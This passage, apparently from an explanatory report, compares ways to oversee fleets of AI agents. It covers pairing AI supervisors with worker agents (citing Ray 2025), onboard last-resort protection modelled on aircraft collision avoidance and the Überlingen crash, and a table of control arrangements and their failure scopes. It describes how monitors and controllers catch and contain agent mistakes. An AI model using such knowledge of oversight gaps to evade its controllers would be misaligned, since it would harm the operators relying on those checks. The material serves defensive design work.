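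An operator with several AI supervisors also has to decide which agents each one watches. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, uses an economic model in which agents respond to rewards and supervision is costly. In the model, matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. The paper has no experiment, and the efficient pairing isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose two workers make harmful mistakes in 1% and 5% of their actions, and two supervisors catch 99% and 90% of mistakes. If the better supervisor watches the better worker, uncaught mistakes make up 0.01% of the better worker's actions and 0.5% of the other's. If the supervisors are swapped, the figures are 0.1% and 0.05%. If both workers do the same amount of work and their mistakes are equally harmful, the swap cuts the harm by about 70%.

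### Last-resort protection on each agent

Whatever the arrangement, an agent may lose contact with its controller or receive a wrong permission. To guard against similar failures in aviation, airliners carry a collision avoidance system that works independently of the air traffic controllers who normally keep them apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how close they will come. If a collision looks likely within the next half minute or so, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.

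Two layers of protection can conflict. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller noticed late that two aircraft were converging and told a Russian airliner to descend. Moments later, the airliner's onboard collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft, a cargo jet, also descended, as its system had instructed. The two aircraft collided, and 71 people died. International rules now make it clear that pilots should follow the onboard system even if the controller disagrees. An operator of AI agents likewise has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority when instructions conflict.

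Onboard protection suits hazards that an agent can detect and avoid by itself, such as a robot colliding with a person. It can't enforce a shared budget, because no agent can keep to one alone. It may also be less reliable than it seems. Haxthausen and Peleska note that engineers did not trust automatic braking enough to rely on it alone, so railways also set nearby points to divert a train that fails to stop.

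### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Invariants it can keep | What a single failure affects | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | Any that it can check, including shared totals | The whole fleet | One exchange with the controller per action |
| One controller per area | Rules within an area or at a border; shared totals only through allowances | One area and its borders | Short inside an area, longer at borders |
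| Trackside units that trains reserve | Exclusive use of each section | The track around the failed unit | One exchange with each unit involved |
| A shield for each agent or group | Global rules that engineers can split into local ones | That group, and any that rely on its guarantees | Very little |
| A team with an AI safety lead | None with certainty | Possibly the whole project | As long as the lead takes to check the work |
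| Last-resort protection on each agent | None across the fleet; it can prevent some local accidents | One agent and whatever is near it | Almost none |

The third column applies only if faults stay in the area where they start. If every area runs the same software, a common-cause failure can affect them all, as it did in Poland.

An operator can use different arrangements for different rules. A fleet of purchasing agents, for example, could have a separate controller for each office's files, a spending cap on each agent, and one component that tracks spending against the shared budget. That component can run on several machines, but they must agree on a single count. The operator can't split this count among separate controllers if the fleet must never overspend and any agent must be able to use whatever money is left.
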